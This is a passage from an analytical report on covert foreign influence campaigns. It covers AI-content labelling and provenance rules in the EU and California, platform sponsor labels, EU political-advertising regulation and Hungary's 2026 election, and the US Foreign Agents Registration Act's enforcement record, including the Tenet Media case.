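Most viewers will never check provenance data themselves, so they depend on social media platforms to read it and display a label. In 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that it was AI-made, and it made the notice hard to find, according to *Platform Transparency Falters*. The others ignored the metadata or stripped it out. Investigators could still recover ignored metadata by downloading the video, but if the metadata had been stripped, they would have to ask the platform for the original upload.

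A test of a single video cannot show how often platforms fail to label AI content. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested 516 posts on five platforms in October 2025 and found repeated failures on all five.

Indicator tested the platforms again in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. All the platforms except Instagram had improved since October.

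Some of the failures began with the AI tools. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. But Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai service, even though it sits on C2PA's steering committee. The device used for the upload also affected whether a label appeared.

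At these rates, a missing label is weak evidence that a post is real. Suppose 30% of the posts in a collection are AI-made and the platform never mislabels a real one. An unlabeled post would still have a 27% chance of being AI-made at Instagram's rate and a 12% chance at LinkedIn's. Both figures are probably too low for covert operations, because Indicator used tools from three large American companies, while an operator can choose a tool that adds no mark.

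Public detectors have not filled the gap. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six, and fooled five of them.

### A paid commentator and an AI-made pundit

If one of Tenet's commentators had recorded his show on a camera that signs its footage, the camera would have recorded the device and the time, and the editing program would have added its own manifest. Every signature would have been valid. A viewer who opened the record would have correctly learned that a real man had spoken in front of a real camera.

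RT's alleged payments would not have made the information in a recording's Content Credentials false, and the record has no required field for the sponsor's name. The credentials might even have helped the sponsor if viewers had mistaken a verified recording for an independent opinion.

An AI-made pundit is easier to catch, but only if the video generator marks its output and the mark survives when the operator adds a voice from another service, adds subtitles and exports the result. The platform must then keep the mark and act on it. The operator can avoid the mark by running an open model, or remove it by recording the finished video from a screen.

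When a mark survives, it is most useful as a lead, because a signature from a commercial AI service identifies the company that may hold records about the operator.

Provenance data could also help people whose faces an operator has used without permission, like the influencers imitated by the network that targeted Canadians. If an influencer had signed the original video, with a timestamp from a trusted service, the record would show that the original existed before the fake appeared, though it would not identify who altered it.

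### Adding a name to the record

The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* extends the standard to allow a separate signature that links a named person or organisation to a particular file. Software can then check separately which product made the record and who put their name to the file.

Signing content would be most useful against impersonation. If The Washington Post had signed its articles and videos, Doppelganger's copies of its website could not have carried a valid signature from the newspaper. But a missing signature would warn readers only if the newspaper signed everything and readers routinely checked.

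Identity signatures would do much less to expose a paid commentator. Tim Pool could truthfully sign his show under his own name, and Tenet could truthfully sign it as the publisher. The extension also lets a signer describe how the named person or organisation is connected to the file. An honest sponsor could use this to declare its role, but a sponsor that invented a banker to hide its involvement would not.

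A signed declaration might still be of some use afterwards. If a company signed a statement that it had funded a video itself, and bank records later showed otherwise, the company would find it difficult to blame the false statement on an intern or a forged screenshot.

### Marking duties in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for companies that provide AI systems and for "deployers", the people and organisations that use them professionally. Providers must ensure that AI-made images, audio, video and text carry a detectable, machine-readable mark. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

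The duties began on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's Digital Omnibus, an amending law adopted that July (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), gave providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. That period has now ended. The amendment did not postpone the deployers' duty to label.

A voluntary code of practice calls for providers to mark AI-generated content in several layers, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Google has signed the code. Breaking the law itself can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026).

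Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50, a realistic AI persona counts as a deepfake even if it does not resemble any particular person, so an invented pundit needs a visible label. The operator cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, because viewers would need special software to read it.

The rules for text are looser. Providers have to mark text that a model has substantially rewritten, but not AI translations. A propagandist could therefore write one article and have AI translate it into ten languages without the translations having to be marked. Deployers can also publish AI-written text without a label if somebody has properly reviewed it and a person or company takes editorial responsibility.

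None of this requires anyone to name a client. The guidelines state that marking focuses on how content came about, "not on who created the content", and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose, for data protection reasons. A client that commissions the work is not necessarily a deployer either. Mishcon de Reya notes that a company is not a deployer if it orders an advertisement from an agency and leaves the agency to decide how to use AI. By the same reasoning, a ministry that left those decisions to a contractor might have no duty to label anything.

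The guidance on AI agents comes closer to requiring disclosure of a sponsor. If an agent is likely to deal with people directly, its provider must design it to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. But a fake commenter run by a marketing agency might have to name only the agency, not its client.

The labelling duty could still help investigators by giving regulators a simpler case to prove. A regulator could fine an agency such as LKM for publishing unlabelled AI articles on its fake news sites without identifying its clients. The agency could claim that it had reviewed the articles, but under the guidelines, whoever has editorial responsibility is expected to publish their identity and contact details, and naming invented journalists does not satisfy this. An investigation might then reveal the agency's contracts and the names of its clients.

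### California's rules for platforms

California's AI Transparency Act also became operative on 2 August 2026, after the state postponed it from 1 January. It applies to publicly available AI services with more than one million monthly visitors or users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). It covers images, video and audio, but not AI-written articles.

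According to the National Law Review, providers' main duties are to embed a hidden disclosure, give users the option of a visible one, and offer a free detection tool. The hidden disclosure must identify the provider and the AI system, which would give an investigator the same kind of lead as a C2PA signature.

The law will soon go further than the EU's on what platforms must do. The European Commission only encourages platforms to preserve marks. BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853* gives the dates for California's later duties:

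| Date | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Deployers must label deepfakes and some AI text; new AI systems must mark their output | Large AI services must mark their output and offer a detector |
| 2 December 2026 | AI systems already on the market must mark their output | No new duty |
| 1 January 2027 | No new duty | Large platforms must detect provenance data that follows a recognised standard |
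| 1 January 2028 | No new duty | New cameras and recorders must offer users the option of marking what they capture |

In Indicator's tests, several platforms failed to label content even when the tool had marked it. The 2027 duty could improve on those results, but it cannot help with files that have no mark.

### Labels that name the sponsor

Platforms have a simpler tool for disclosing payment, a paid-partnership label that creators can switch on when they upload a sponsored post. On Instagram, the label can include the business partner's name. YouTube's standard notice shows that a video includes paid promotion but does not name the sponsor.

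These labels depend on the creator's honesty, and most of the sponsored posts in the hand-labelled study described earlier had no disclosure. Those posts were mostly commercial, and creators would presumably disclose even less often when a sponsor pays for secrecy.

An honest creator may also name the wrong sponsor. A Tenet commentator who labelled their work accurately would have named only Tenet. FARA's labelling requirement goes further because it covers the foreign principal behind the agent.

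The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), on political advertising, is also meant to reveal who is behind the immediate payer. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label that names the sponsor and a fuller notice that includes the source of the money and whether it came from inside or outside the EU.

If a company like Tenet had published political advertisements in Europe, an accurate notice would have had to tell viewers about funding from outside the EU, though it might not have mentioned Russia.

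Bressanelli and Bernardi (2026), in *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising*, describe several other rules that could help investigators:

- In the three months before an election or referendum, sponsors must be EU citizens, permanent residents with a vote, or EU companies that nobody outside the EU ultimately owns or controls.
- Firms that provide political advertising services must ask sponsors to declare that they meet these conditions.
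- These firms must keep records for seven years and give them to journalists and certain researchers on request, although very small businesses are exempt if such work is marginal to what they do.

Access to records is potentially the most valuable of these, because journalists can rarely see who paid. But the records are only as accurate as the sponsor's declaration. If Tenet's fictional investor had claimed French citizenship, he would have appeared to meet the conditions.

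The regulation treats influencers who publish political advertisements as publishers with their own labelling duties. It counts free travel and other benefits as payment. Messages from anyone other than a politician or party fall under the regulation only if they are both likely and intended to influence a vote or a law. It excludes personal opinions and content under a media outlet's editorial responsibility.

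Many of Tenet's videos were about crime or gender and might have fallen outside this definition. But charities already worry that the current wording could cover ordinary campaigning, and a broader definition would make that more likely.

### Hungary's 2026 election

Meta and Google responded to the regulation by refusing political advertisements in the EU. Google also removed seven years of European political advertisements from its public archive, so researchers lost records of old campaigns as well as new ones.

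In Hungary's parliamentary election of April 2026, political advertising continued on Meta without the labels, according to *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a report by the European civil liberties group Liberties. One pro-government network launched 183 political advertisements after the ban and spent an estimated €200,000 or more. Meta eventually classified 84% of them as political, but many had already reached large audiences. It removed individual advertisements without stopping the network from submitting slightly altered versions.

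Advertisers could also hide who they were. On 30 March, somebody created a Facebook profile under the name "Spingler Károly", with a picture of a Russian businessman, and soon ran at least 34 ads promoting pro-government messages. Before Meta removed many of the ads, they reached at least 6.8 million users for about €5,000, or less than €1 per thousand users.

The picture is poor evidence of a Russian sponsor, because anyone can copy a photograph, but it is much better evidence that Meta's checks on advertisers were weak. Other pages used opposition-style branding to promote candidates from two small parties, so readers who trusted the branding would have misidentified the sponsor. Both parties denied any connection with the pages.

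Liberties relied on cases that Hungarian journalists and researchers had already found, so its report cannot establish what share of political advertising went undeclared. Researchers also had a much clearer view of Meta than of TikTok or YouTube. Liberties found some evidence of covert offers to small influencers on TikTok, but could not tell whether few cases were documented there because enforcement was good or because access to data was poor.

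TikTok bans paid political posts, including those in which a creator is paid to support a politician. The ban may discourage some sponsors, but it gives creators who accept payment anyway a reason to hide it, because a post will probably be removed if they disclose the payment and may stay up if they don't. They also have no permitted way to label these posts as sponsored.

During the official campaign, Hungary had no working authority to enforce the regulation. EU law sets a maximum fine of 6% of annual income or turnover but no minimum, so even a country with a working authority could impose penalties too small to matter.

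The European Commission launched a pilot version of a public archive of online political advertisements on 12 October 2026, six months after the Hungarian vote. According to the Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, the archive will show who paid for each advertisement, how much they spent and where the funding came from. Liberties wants it to include advertisements that platforms later remove, and suggests a separate archive for paid influencer posts.

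Both archives would depend on someone declaring the payment, so their main use against a covert sponsor may be indirect. If a bank record shows that a commentator received money for a political post and the archive has no entry for it, investigators have evidence of a breach even before they know whose money it was.

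## The US Foreign Agents Registration Act and its enforcement record

Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938 in response to foreign propaganda before the Second World War. Since then, American law has required people who speak for foreign sponsors to disclose that they do. Legislators hoped that a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter propagandists, according to FARA.us, a reference site run by the law firm Caplin & Drysdale. The EU, by comparison, began requiring political advertisements to name their sponsors only in 2025.

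FARA requires agents of foreign principals to disclose their work, but it does not ban any speech. An agent must register with the Justice Department within ten days of becoming one, file its contracts, and report its income and spending every six months. It must also put a conspicuous statement on the material it distributes, naming the foreign principal. If Tenet Media had complied, its videos would have carried a label naming RT. A foreign principal can be a government, political party, company or private individual.

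### What prosecutors must prove

A criminal case for failing to register has four elements:

- a foreign principal;
- agency, meaning that the accused acted at the principal's order or request, or under its direction or control;
- a covered activity in the United States, such as trying to sway the public on policy, working as a publicist, handing out the principal's money or lobbying officials;
- wilfulness, which generally means that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful.

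Payment is not on the list, though it is often good evidence of agency.

The Act covers a broad range of activities. In October 2024, the Justice Department advised the American subsidiary of a foreign state media company to register, even though it planned only "non-political, cultural and educational programming" for emigrants, according to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025*. The department reasoned that the programmes would serve the state's strategic goals, such as encouraging emigrants to return.

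FARA also covers people who take orders from a company that a foreign principal finances "in whole or in major part". Nearly 90% of the deposits in Tenet's account were wire transfers from abroad, so a commentator who followed Tenet's instructions might count as an agent even without having heard of RT. American news organisations are exempt only if US citizens own at least 80% of them and no foreign principal funds or directs them. Tenet might not have qualified, because its founders were Canadian and its funding allegedly came from Russia.

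The best evidence of wilfulness is a sign that the accused had considered registering. Samuel Patten, a consultant who worked for a Ukrainian oligarch, had registered for another client and had asked the oligarch whether to register for him too, FARA.us reports. Elena Branson, who ran a pro-Russian centre in New York, allegedly emailed a Russian Embassy account to ask about the registration rules and then never registered, according to the Department of Justice's *Recent Cases*.

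Prosecutors often use a related law, section 951 of the federal criminal code, instead of FARA or alongside it. Section 951 requires agents of foreign governments to notify the attorney general before they act.

| | FARA | Section 951 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the agent serves | A foreign government, party, company or individual | A foreign government or official |
| Link between them | Order, request, direction or control | Agreement to operate under direction or control |
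| What the agent does | Political, publicity and similar work | Almost anything except ordinary legal business |
| Must the agent know that the conduct is unlawful? | Yes, for a criminal conviction | No |
| Maximum prison term | Five years | Ten years |

Section 951 cases usually involve spying, secret information-gathering or buying technology for a foreign government, according to *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. But prosecutors have also used the section against people accused of spreading propaganda.

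### Why shared opinions are not agency

In 1951, the Justice Department prosecuted the Peace Information Center, an American group that circulated a petition against nuclear weapons, and its chairman, the historian W. E. B. Du Bois. The group promoted the same cause as a peace committee in Europe. The judge acquitted the defendants because prosecutors had not shown that they were the committee's agents.

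Close ties to a registered foreign agent may not be enough to make a publication an agent under FARA. *The Irish People*, a New York weekly, shared staff, offices and telephones with the Irish Northern Aid Committee, a registered agent of the Irish Republican Army, and received money from it. In 1986, an appeals court held that these facts and "a coincidence of editorial views" were not enough to establish agency, FARA.us reports. The court sent the case back, and the newspaper then settled by agreeing to disclose more.

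In a 1982 case against the committee itself, another appeals court had interpreted "request" as something between a command and a plea. A government's general call for sympathisers to oppose sanctions therefore does not make them all its agents. Asking a particular person to cover a particular story, as Elena Afanasyeva did after the attack on the Moscow music venue, is much closer to what the court meant.

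The prosecution of Bijan Rafiekian under section 951 produced the fullest recent discussion of agency. A client hired his consulting firm in 2016 to campaign for the extradition of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish cleric living in the United States. The firm later registered under FARA and named a Dutch company as its only foreign principal. Prosecutors argued that the Turkish government was behind that company, and that senior Turkish officials had approved the budget and received regular updates through an intermediary.

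A jury convicted Rafiekian in 2019, but the trial judge found the evidence insufficient. An appeals court reinstated the verdict in 2021. Its ruling also protects independent speakers, because a person who only acts in parallel with a foreign government or pursues the same goal is not its agent. The person must agree to operate under the government's direction or control, although the control need not be as close as an employer's.

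The appeals court had thought that a reasonable jury could infer an agreement from the evidence, but the trial judge, who had heard the witnesses, was unconvinced and ordered a new trial. The appeals court upheld that order in 2023, and the department dropped the case soon afterwards. The case shows that tracing a payment to a foreign company may not be enough for a conviction when the evidence of who gave that company its orders is only indirect.

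A contract can make it much easier to determine whether someone is a foreign agent. RM Broadcasting, a Florida company that helped to distribute the Russian radio channel Sputnik, argued that it was not Russia's agent. But its agreement with a Russian state-owned enterprise obliged it to broadcast the programmes without edits. In 2019 a federal court ordered the company to register, regardless of its own political opinions.

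Evidence of instructions from a foreign government may still fail to persuade a jury to convict. Prosecutors said that Thomas Barrack, an adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, sought and received talking points from Emirati officials for his television interviews. Jurors acquitted him in 2022 without having to give reasons, so the verdict does not establish that accepting talking points is lawful.

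### When the speaker does not know

A criminal conviction under FARA requires a wilful violation, so a commentator can avoid one by not knowing about the law or by believing that the money comes from a Belgian banker rather than the Russian government. Under section 951, ignorance of the law is no defence, but a mistake about who is paying usually is, because a commentator cannot agree to work under the Russian government's direction without knowing that it is involved.

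By the indictment's account, the Tenet commentators it describes as deceived committed no crime under either law, even if one of them did what RT wanted. CJR's *The Battle for the American Mind* (2026) reports that Benny Johnson promoted the claim that Ukraine was responsible for the music venue attack. He may have picked up the claim elsewhere, and even if he was following Afanasyeva's request, he could have committed a crime only if he knew whose request it was.

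This defence is limited because courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. A commentator who asks for the investor's biography and receives a forged one has a stronger defence than one who decides not to ask.

Tenet's founders are in a different position because of their messages about "the Russians". But a FARA prosecution would also need evidence that they knew their conduct was unlawful.

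### The record since 2016

The Justice Department brought only seven criminal prosecutions under FARA between 1966 and 2015, according to a 2016 inspector general's report cited in Mondaq's *DOJ Successfully Prosecutes Pras Michel for FARA Violations*. *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security Enforcement* (Ariail, Stanford and colleagues, 2025) explains that the report found no comprehensive enforcement strategy, and that Russian interference in the 2016 election then made FARA a higher priority.

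FARA.us, the Justice Department, Mayer Brown, and Ariail and colleagues together list 23 criminal cases since the report. This total counts co-defendants as one case and includes three cases under a related ban on public officials acting as foreign agents.

| Outcome | Cases | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty plea | 9 | Manafort, Gates, Patten, Chaudhry, Zuberi, Lum Davis, Broidy, Girgis, Bendler |
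| Conviction at trial | 3 | Michel, Menendez, Rivera and Nuhfer |
| Conviction set aside, then case dropped | 1 | Rafiekian |
| Acquittal | 1 | Craig |
| Deferred prosecution agreement | 1 | Bennett and Watts |
| FARA-related charges dropped | 1 | Cuellar |
| Pardon before trial | 1 | Afrasiabi |
| No reported outcome | 6 | Branson, Luft, Terry, Sun, the two RT employees, Rivera's second case |

That is more than two cases a year, compared with about one every seven years before. The table leaves out cases brought only under section 951, such as Barrack's. It also omits the 2018 indictment of the Internet Research Agency, because the main charge was conspiracy to defraud the United States. Presidents later granted clemency to five of the defendants: Manafort, Broidy, Zuberi, Cuellar and Afrasiabi.

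Only three of the 23 cases involved people who regularly commented in public, and only the Tenet case involved social media influencers. None of the three has led to a reported conviction. The two RT employees in the Tenet case have not appeared in court. Kaveh Afrasiabi, a political scientist, allegedly took money from Iranian diplomats while defending Iran's positions on television and in articles, but President Biden pardoned him as part of a prisoner swap. The case against Sue Mi Terry was unresolved at the last report.

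At least five other cases included some articles, websites or public relations work, but most of the 23 were mainly about private lobbying. Elliott Broidy, for example, took $9 million to try to soften the US government's approach to a Malaysian embezzlement scandal. Lobbying is probably easier to prosecute because the officials the accused lobbied can testify about it, while a paid commentator's audience can't testify about who paid.

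Of the concluded cases, the one most like a covert online campaign ended without a conviction. Barry Bennett's lobbying firm had registered as an agent of Qatar. He and Douglas Watts also set up Yemen Watch, an unregistered company that spent $773,000 on social media posts, opinion articles, a documentary series and other material attacking Saudi Arabia. In 2024, Bennett agreed to pay a fine of $100,000 and Watts one of $25,000, together 16% of the campaign's cost.

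Pierre Girgis pleaded guilty to distributing material for the Egyptian government without the disclosure statement that FARA requires. Of the Act's offences, this labelling offence most directly concerns what audiences see. But prosecutors had originally charged him under section 951 over matters such as tracking the Egyptian president's opponents, and the labelling offence was a lesser charge carrying at most six months in prison.

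### Terry, Sun and Rivera

Prosecutors accuse Terry, a former CIA analyst who worked at American think tanks, of writing articles and giving interviews at the request of South Korean intelligence officers. They say the officers gave her luxury goods, dinners and more than $37,000 for a think tank programme she controlled. She argued that prosecutors had unfairly singled her out over work for a close ally. The Justice Department replied that FARA applies to any undisclosed principal, friendly or not. A hearing on her motion to dismiss was due in January 2026, according to Mayer Brown.

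Linda Sun, a former aide to two governors of New York, is accused of using her position to help the Chinese government. A judge declared a mistrial in December 2025 after jurors deadlocked on every count, and prosecutors said they would retry her. FARA.us's list of resolved prosecutions, which runs to May 2026, includes neither her case nor Terry's.

David Rivera, a former congressman from Florida, is the most recent person on that list. On 1 May 2026, after a five-week trial, a jury convicted him and his associate Esther Nuhfer of failing to register, according to FARA.us. Rivera had signed a $50 million contract with a subsidiary of Venezuela's state oil company, and prosecutors said he used it to lobby secretly for better relations between the United States and Venezuela. He faces up to 60 years in prison, mostly because of money-laundering and related charges, and the court scheduled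 sentencing for July. A second case, over lobbying for a sanctioned Venezuelan businessman, was still at the evidence-gathering stage at the start of the year.

### The weakness of civil enforcement

When a violation is not wilful, the Justice Department can only ask a court to order someone to register or to stop acting as an agent. It cannot impose a civil fine, although the law firm Skadden agreed to give up $4.6 million in a 2019 settlement over its work for Ukraine.

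Three civil disputes have reached a judgment since 2016. The Justice Department won against RM Broadcasting and against a Pennsylvania consultancy that did not respond to the suit. It lost against Steve Wynn, a casino owner who had allegedly passed a Chinese request to President Trump. Courts held that the department could not make Wynn register once his alleged relationship with China had ended.

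A court had applied the same reasoning decades earlier to John McGoff, a newspaper owner. Prosecutors alleged that he took $11 million from South Africa's apartheid government to buy *The Washington Star* and promote the government's views. According to Caplin & Drysdale, the court dismissed the charges in 1986 because any duty to register had ended with his activities in 1979, so the five-year limit for bringing charges had passed.

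These rulings suit a sponsor who buys speech in small amounts. If the American who posted the Haitian voter video for $100 really did not know about his payer's Russian connections, he committed no crime under FARA. If their arrangement ended before anyone discovered it, the Wynn ruling would also prevent the department from making him register.

The Justice Department does not always sue when it could. In 2020 it told AJ+, an American affiliate of the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera, to register within 30 days. FARA.us found that more than five years later, AJ+ had not registered and the department had not gone to court.

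### The February 2025 memorandum

On 5 February 2025, her first day as attorney general, Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under FARA and section 951 to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors", as quoted by FARA.us. She told the department's FARA staff to focus on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance. She also disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, citing a need to free resources and end the risk of "further weaponization" of prosecutors' powers.

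Responsible Statecraft's *Lobbyists win* objected that the Justice Department had brought only 13 FARA cases in three years, several of them against prominent Democrats, which does not suggest a campaign against one party. It also argued that a promise of civil enforcement means little without civil fines. Bondi herself had once registered as an agent for Qatar. CJR exaggerates in calling the memorandum a move to "dissolve" FARA, because only Congress can repeal the act and the duty to register did not change.

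Most pending cases also continued. The exception was the case against Representative Henry Cuellar, whom prosecutors accused of taking bribes from an Azerbaijani energy company and a Mexican bank. The prosecutors cited the memorandum when they asked a judge to drop the charges that he had acted as a foreign agent. Mayer Brown suspects that the decision had as much to do with the administration's views on prosecuting elected officials as with FARA.

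A new case like Tenet would be harder to fit within the memorandum. RT is a state body and its employees allegedly used false names, but they were buying videos, not stealing secrets. Whether this counts as similar to espionage could depend on whether the prosecutor wants to bring the case.

Closing the task force may matter more than the rule on charges. Mayer Brown describes the task force as the source of many of the department's foreign influence investigations, and it had the power to get bank records and private messages. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also shut its election security division, and in April 2025 the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation. That August, the director of national intelligence announced that she would break up the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its work to other offices.

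The FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence attributed the Haitian voter video to Russia. Each has since lost a unit that specialized in such work. They can still investigate, but fewer people are assigned to detect similar videos.

### Signs of revival

Enforcement began to recover in September 2025, though with different targets. A presidential memorandum told the FBI's terrorism task forces to investigate FARA violations by non-governmental organisations and by Americans with close ties to foreign governments, if they funded or supported groups that encourage domestic terrorism. Danilewitz, Chakravarty and colleagues, in *The Foreign Agents Registration Act*, expected more scrutiny of think tanks, universities and cultural groups. Several states, including Texas and Nebraska, have also passed their own foreign-agent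 laws.

By 2026, Cohen, Petersen and Burbage saw FARA enforcement as increasingly aggressive (*DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*). On 16 September, the Justice Department publicly warned that both citizens and foreigners could face prosecution under FARA or section 951. The warning mentioned intermediaries, false affiliations and covert funding, methods RT allegedly used with Tenet.

The new indictments have not yet matched that warning. In November, prosecutors charged Igor D'iu, a Russian, with watching a Silicon Valley technology and defence company for Russia, according to the Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026). That is close to traditional espionage. The department's *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026) reports that on 1 December a grand jury charged a Chinese citizen whom border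 officers had encountered at Detroit's airport with acting as an unregistered agent and lying to federal agents.

The department is also rewriting its FARA regulations, a process it began in December 2021. In August 2026 it announced that it was considering a final rule with "many, but not all" of the changes it had proposed in January 2025. Covington reports that the rule would widen exemptions that companies and law firms often use and clarify how to label digital media. The department made the announcement less than a week after Todd Blanche became attorney general and gave no completion date.

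### What became of Tenet

The Tenet case has had no reported progress since the September 2024 indictment. *The Canadians Tied to a Russian Influence Scandal Are Back* (St. Denis, 2026) reports that the two RT employees are probably still in Russia and that the Justice Department would not discuss the investigation. CJR describes the case as open but paralysed.

Prosecutors have never charged Lauren Chen or Liam Donovan, Tenet's founders. On the day of the indictment, about 30 FBI agents searched the couple's house in Nashville, took their electronic devices and froze their bank accounts. The couple lost the right to work in the United States and left. Chen says that the allegations were untrue and that the videos reflected the creators' sincere beliefs. The creators' sincerity is plausible, but it does not rebut the allegation that Russia secretly paid for the videos.

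Former prosecutors gave CJR several possible reasons for the lack of charges, all of them speculative. The evidence may have been too weak, or Chen may have given the government information in return for immunity. The department may also have wanted to expose the operation without a long trial. Either the difficulty of proving wilfulness or an undisclosed agreement would be enough to explain the decision.

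The couple returned to Nashville in December 2025. Joe Rittenhouse, a senior adviser at the State Department, publicly celebrated his part in bringing them back, and Chen thanked the FBI's new leadership. She started a new video show in April 2026. The officials' help shows that the administration was sympathetic to her, but it does not establish that the indictment was wrong.

A future administration could still charge Tenet's founders. The statute of limitations for FARA charges is five years, and Tenet was active until September 2024, so prosecutors would have until about September 2029. The next presidential term begins in January of that year, which would leave a new administration about eight months.

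The commentators' audiences have grown, according to Jared Holt, a podcaster who follows right-wing media. In May 2026, Benny Johnson had six million YouTube subscribers, Dave Rubin had 3.2 million and Tim Pool had 1.4 million. Pool had also joined the White House press pool. The growth is good evidence that exposure did not drive their audiences away, but it does not show that the scandal helped them, because YouTube channels that publish every day tend to gain subscribers anyway. Marcus Kolga, who monitors disinformation in Canada, told St. Denis that nobody is suggesting they still benefit from Russian money.

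### A disclosed campaign for Israel

A firm can register under FARA and still leave viewers unaware of a payment. In September 2025, the firm Bridges Partners registered for its work on an influencer campaign for Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its filing showed that the ministry's money came through the German branch of the advertising group Havas. Invoices for June to November totalled $900,000 for a group of 14 to 18 influencers.

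The firm expected 75 to 90 posts by the end of September and, according to its papers, budgeted about $550,000 for that period after other costs. If all of this went to the influencers, they received roughly $6,100 to $7,300 a post. That is at least 60 times what the American received for the Haitian video, but much less than the $100,000 an episode that Tenet paid one commentator.

The Bridges Partners filing disclosed the state, the intermediary and the budget, so no investigator had to trace shell companies to find them. But it didn't name the influencers being paid. In the Tenet case, bank records identified the commentators' companies but didn't show which state was paying them.

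The filing therefore gave viewers no way to tell the campaign's videos from the many unpaid pro-Israel videos that autumn. They could learn about the payment only from a label on the post itself, and without a list of accounts, outsiders could not check whether the posts had the label that FARA requires. A rule requiring agents to list the accounts they pay and link to each post would fix this, and the pending regulations on digital labelling are an obvious place for it.

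### The case against broad enforcement

FARA covers much more than secret propaganda. In October 2024, the Justice Department advised an American to register before campaigning for a foreign environmental group, partly because one foreign government seemed likely to benefit most. It gave similar advice to an American nonprofit that planned to hold a conference abroad with a foreign research institute. Mayer Brown warns that the law's breadth makes it an attractive way to target people whose foreign ties somebody dislikes.

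The main legal answer to this objection is that FARA requires disclosure without banning anything. In the 1980s, Barry Keene, a California politician, wanted to show three Canadian films without being known for spreading what the law then called "political propaganda". The Supreme Court upheld the label by five votes to three, reasoning that it was neutral and that Keene could still show the films. But the public may not see a legally neutral label as neutral, and few organisations would want to be known as a foreign government's agent.

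A case against members of the African People's Socialist Party, also known as the Uhuru movement, raised this problem more harshly. The socialist weekly The Militant reports in *US court upholds ‘Foreign Agents Registration’ law conviction* (2026) that FBI agents with automatic weapons broke into the group's offices and leaders' homes before dawn in July 2022. Prosecutors said Aleksandr Ionov, a Russian working with his country's security service, had funded and directed political groups, including the defendants', to spread propaganda. The defendants replied that the opinions were their own.

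Jurors found four people guilty of conspiring to act as Russian agents but acquitted them of acting as agents. People can agree to do something without doing it, although The Militant calls the verdicts contradictory. Each defendant received three years' probation and 300 hours of community service. An appeals court upheld the convictions on 5 August 2026, ruling that the law regulates conduct regardless of the speaker's opinions, and that the defendants could be convicted without knowing they had to notify the government.

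The Militant describes the law as FARA, but the charges came under section 951. FARA's wilfulness requirement protects someone who did not know they had to register, but section 951 has no such protection, so the evidence that a speaker agreed to take direction needs to be especially strong.

Recent political demands give civil-liberties groups more reason to worry. In August 2026, the chairman of a Senate committee asked the International Association of Machinists, a union with about 600,000 members, about its links to Cuba's government. In July, federal subpoenas ordered three left-wing organisations, including the media outlet BreakThrough News, to identify their donors. Such subpoenas can be a reasonable way to look for hidden foreign money, but they also expose the names of donors who have done nothing wrong.

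FARA enforcement could next target opponents of data centres. In June, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on public opinion about data centres and complained that it had not charged anyone under FARA. In *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, Klippenstein (2026) interprets the department's September warning as a threat to critics of AI, partly because President Trump had called opposition to AI and data centres a "sick conspiracy" two days earlier. The timing gives this interpretation some support, but the warning named no particular protest.

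OpenAI exposed a covert Chinese campaign against data centres, but this is no reason to suspect residents who object to a data centre near their homes. Investigating them would require evidence that a foreign principal had asked them to speak, such as a payment or a message.

Several reform bills have proposed civil fines, which could give the Justice Department an alternative to seeking prison sentences or doing nothing. A fine for hiding a payment would have suited the Yemen Watch campaign better than a felony charge that prosecutors agreed not to pursue. But penalties that are easier to impose would also make it easier to harass small organisations. Congress could reduce that risk by allowing fines only where there is evidence of specific instructions or concealed foreign money.

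## Registers, bribery charges and sanctions outside the United States

Several democracies have copied FARA's idea of a public register. British prosecutors have used bribery law against a politician who took money for speeches, and European governments have put contractors and commentators on sanctions lists without a trial. These routes require different proof:

| Route | What the authorities must show | Standard of proof | What it has produced |
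|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Someone agreed to influence politics for a foreign state and failed to register | Beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction | 11 public entries in the UK by March 2026, and 11 in Canada by mid-September |
| Bribery charge | Someone agreed to take money for performing a duty improperly | Beyond reasonable doubt | A British politician jailed for ten and a half years |
| Sanctions | A person or company meets the published criteria | A solid factual basis (EU) or reasonable grounds to suspect (UK) | Listings of Voice of Europe, the Social Design Agency and several commentators |

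### The British register

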